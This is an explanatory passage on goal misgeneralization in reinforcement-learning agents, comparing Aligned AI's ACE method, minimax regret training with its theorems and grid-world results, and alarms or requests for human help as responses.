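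1. Collect situations with and without reward from standard levels. Each example contains the last two images, which reveal movement, and a grey bar that encodes the action.
2. Explore 50 levels with displaced coins, moving mainly right, and save the images from the first 50 time steps. The agent receives no rewards here.
3. Compare these images with the examples from the standard levels, and produce two hypotheses about the reward. In this test, one hypothesis rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
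4. Show a person an image that scores highly under each hypothesis, and ask which image shows the correct goal.
5. Train the agent for 100,000 steps in levels with displaced coins, using the chosen hypothesis as the reward.

A "prudent" version leaves out the question to a person and maximises the average of the two hypotheses.

ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it produces the hypotheses. It says ACE uses unlabelled data and diversification (training several models to rely on different features). A published method of this kind, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs and penalises mutual information between their predictions on unlabelled data.

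The coin-and-flag game shows why the unlabelled data have to come from new levels. Suppose two outputs each predict where to stop. In the training levels, they must agree if they both fit the rewards, so they share all 3.32 bits of information about the position. In the new levels, one can predict the coin's position and the other the flag's, which reduces the shared information to zero.

The standard agent and the ACE agent each played 50,000 test levels. The baseline chose randomly among movements to the right, without reacting to the coin.

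| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, with a person's choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The researchers call the last result a more than fourfold improvement because they compare the agents' gains over the baseline. The ACE agent collected about 21% more coins than the standard agent, but still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The paper doesn't include an agent trained on the true reward in these levels, so it is unclear how many misses were due to a lack of skill. The ACE agent's behaviour is more persuasive. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

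ACE received no rewards from the game in the test levels, but a person chose between two reward functions, which gave it one bit of information about the reward. The paper nonetheless describes ACE as using no new reward information. The prudent version did without this choice but still learned from unlabelled images of levels with displaced coins. The results therefore show that an agent can adapt to this shift after encountering it, but don't show that it could have coped from the start.

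Levels without rewards are equally compatible with both hypotheses, and in the ACE experiment a person chose between them. The paper leaves automatic selection to later work, although Fortune (2023) describes ACE as testing which hypothesis best accounts for the new data. The paper's first author, Stuart Armstrong, is a cofounder and the chief technology officer of Aligned AI, which developed ACE and has a commercial interest in the results. He told Fortune that the agent made good progress with half as many examples, and that the company aims to need none. Outside researchers can't repeat the central step from the paper alone.

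Averaging the hypotheses helps only if the agent can do something that earns reward under both. In the coin-and-flag game, the agent can stop at only one position. If the coin and the flag are apart, stopping at either has an average reward of 5, so the prudent agent has no reason to prefer the coin.

### Minimax regret

The other response is to give more influence in training to levels where the goals diverge. Strictly speaking, a single such level ends the ambiguity, but ordinary training may still barely penalise the wrong goal.

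Suppose that the flag is away from the coin in 1% of training levels in the coin-and-flag game, and count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent's regret in a level is how far its expected return falls short of the best possible return there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\theta$ the level and $V$ the expected return. A flag-follower has a regret of 0 when the objects are together and 1 when they are apart. Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the lowest maximum regret. A program called the adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, so for a flag-follower it would choose only levels with the objects apart.

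| How often the agent goes to the flag when the objects are apart | Average return in ordinary training | Regret in the adversary's levels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Always | 0.99 | 1 |

If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible result, ordinary training accepts all three agents. Minimax regret training accepts only agents that go to the flag at most 1% of the time when the objects are apart.

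*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* formalizes this comparison in two theorems that rely on a classification of levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal gets a true return more than $C$ below the best possible. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

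The first theorem concerns ordinary training and assumes that returns under both goals lie between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy with these properties:

- Its average return in training is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.
- It is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment.
- It falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best true return in deployment.

This holds because pursuing the proxy goal loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so the average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. In the example, $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.01, $\beta$ is 0.9 and $C$ can be any number below 1. The flag-follower is such a policy, since it loses 0.9 in deployment. Like the lemma of Friedl and colleagues, the theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

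The second theorem states that if a policy's maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its true return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. A policy that played every level perfectly would have no regret, so the lowest achievable maximum is 0. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on any level the adversary could have chosen, including the deployment levels.

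This guarantee doesn't depend on how rare distinguishing levels are in ordinary training, but it has other conditions. The adversary must be able to choose any level that could occur in deployment and must find the levels with the highest regret. If it finds them only approximately, the guarantee weakens in proportion. The true reward must be reliable in those levels, and the agent must observe the whole level, which isn't the case in CoinRun.

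Suppose that in some levels the coin is behind one of two identical doors, and the agent can't see which and can open only one. No policy can keep its regret below 0.5 in both versions. An agent that goes to the flag half the time in other levels also has a regret of 0.5 there, so correcting that behavior wouldn't lower its maximum regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how, once the agent's regret is within the bound everywhere, the adversary chooses only levels where the agent can't improve.

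### Where minimax regret training failed

The researchers tested the idea in three small grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

Ordinary training drew levels at random from this mixture. PLR, the simpler of the two regret-based methods, stored levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on those. ACCEL, the more flexible method, also made edited copies of these levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position.

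Ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy goal unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and key worlds, or about 1% in the dish world. This is less reassuring than the CoinRun result, where 2% was enough. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The best combination, ACCEL with a program that calculated the highest possible return in each level, was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero.

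Real tasks rarely come with such a program, so the researchers also estimated regret from experience, as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level minus its current average. This estimate can miss distinguishing levels, where the coin and the flag are apart. If a flag-follower has never reached the coin in such a level, its best and current returns are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0 although its true regret is 1. In the key world, where agents rarely achieved a high return by chance in distinguishing levels, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

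Both methods also had trouble when distinguishing levels were very rare. PLR can store a level only after encountering it, and ACCEL's edits in the main experiments never moved the cheese, so neither method could introduce distinguishing levels if training had none. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese anywhere succeeded even then. Whoever set up the training had to allow that edit, but didn't need to know that the agent would otherwise head for the corner. Even some of the successful agents still failed to get the cheese in certain positions.

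Training for longer was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish world, agents given ordinary training for 1.5 billion steps still handled rare distinguishing levels less well than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

Choosing levels with low returns instead of high regret didn't work either. For most training mixtures in the corner world, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored had walls blocking the way to the cheese. The agent can learn nothing from these levels. Their regret is zero, so an adversary that maximises regret wouldn't favour them.

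### Stopping the agent or asking a person

An alarm during deployment can stop the agent or hand control to a person. Unlike minimax regret training, it doesn't require the designer to produce the troublesome levels in advance.

| Response | What it needs | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward hypotheses (ACE) | Images from levels where the goals diverge, practice there, and ideally a person's choice | After such levels appear |
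| Minimax regret training | A way to generate such levels, a reliable reward in them and a good estimate of regret | Before deployment |
| Alarm that stops the agent | A detector that reacts in time and a safe way to stop | During deployment |
| Request for help | A detector that reacts in time and a person who knows what to do | During deployment |

Stopping is useful only if it is better than failing. In the coin-and-flag game, stopping early earns no reward, the same as stopping at the flag. For a vehicle, stopping may prevent a collision, but it may also block the road.

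An agent can preserve its performance by asking for help, but it may have to ask often. If it asks where to go whenever the coin and the flag are apart, it will ask in 90% of the new levels. With ACE, a person needs to answer only one question about the goal, provided that one of the two hypotheses is right.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when an agent can safely ask a mentor for help less and less often. In their model, the agent tries to maximise the product of its probabilities of avoiding irreparable harm at each step. Even with a 99.9% chance of avoiding harm at each of 500 steps, the chance of avoiding it throughout is only about 61%. The agent never observes these probabilities and can learn only by asking the mentor what to do.

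Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. More precisely, the loss in safety is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the situations. Even so, they proved that in general an agent that asks in a shrinking fraction of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, there is an algorithm that becomes almost as safe as the mentor while its rate of asking falls to zero. (For some of these classes, the situations must also not be too concentrated on a few cases.)

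The assumption about similar situations is hard to satisfy when the coin has been moved. Two images that differ only in the coin's position are nearly identical but can require different actions, which is possible only if $L$ is large. Comparing the positions of the coin and the flag would measure similarity better, but the agent or its monitor would first have to extract those positions from the images.

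An alarm can also collect the levels that the other responses need. ACE explored 50 levels with displaced coins. If 1% of levels in deployment had a displaced coin, 50 levels chosen at random would probably contain none, and finding 50 displaced coins would take about 5,000 levels. An alarm that recognised these levels could save them for a person to label or for the agent to practise on.
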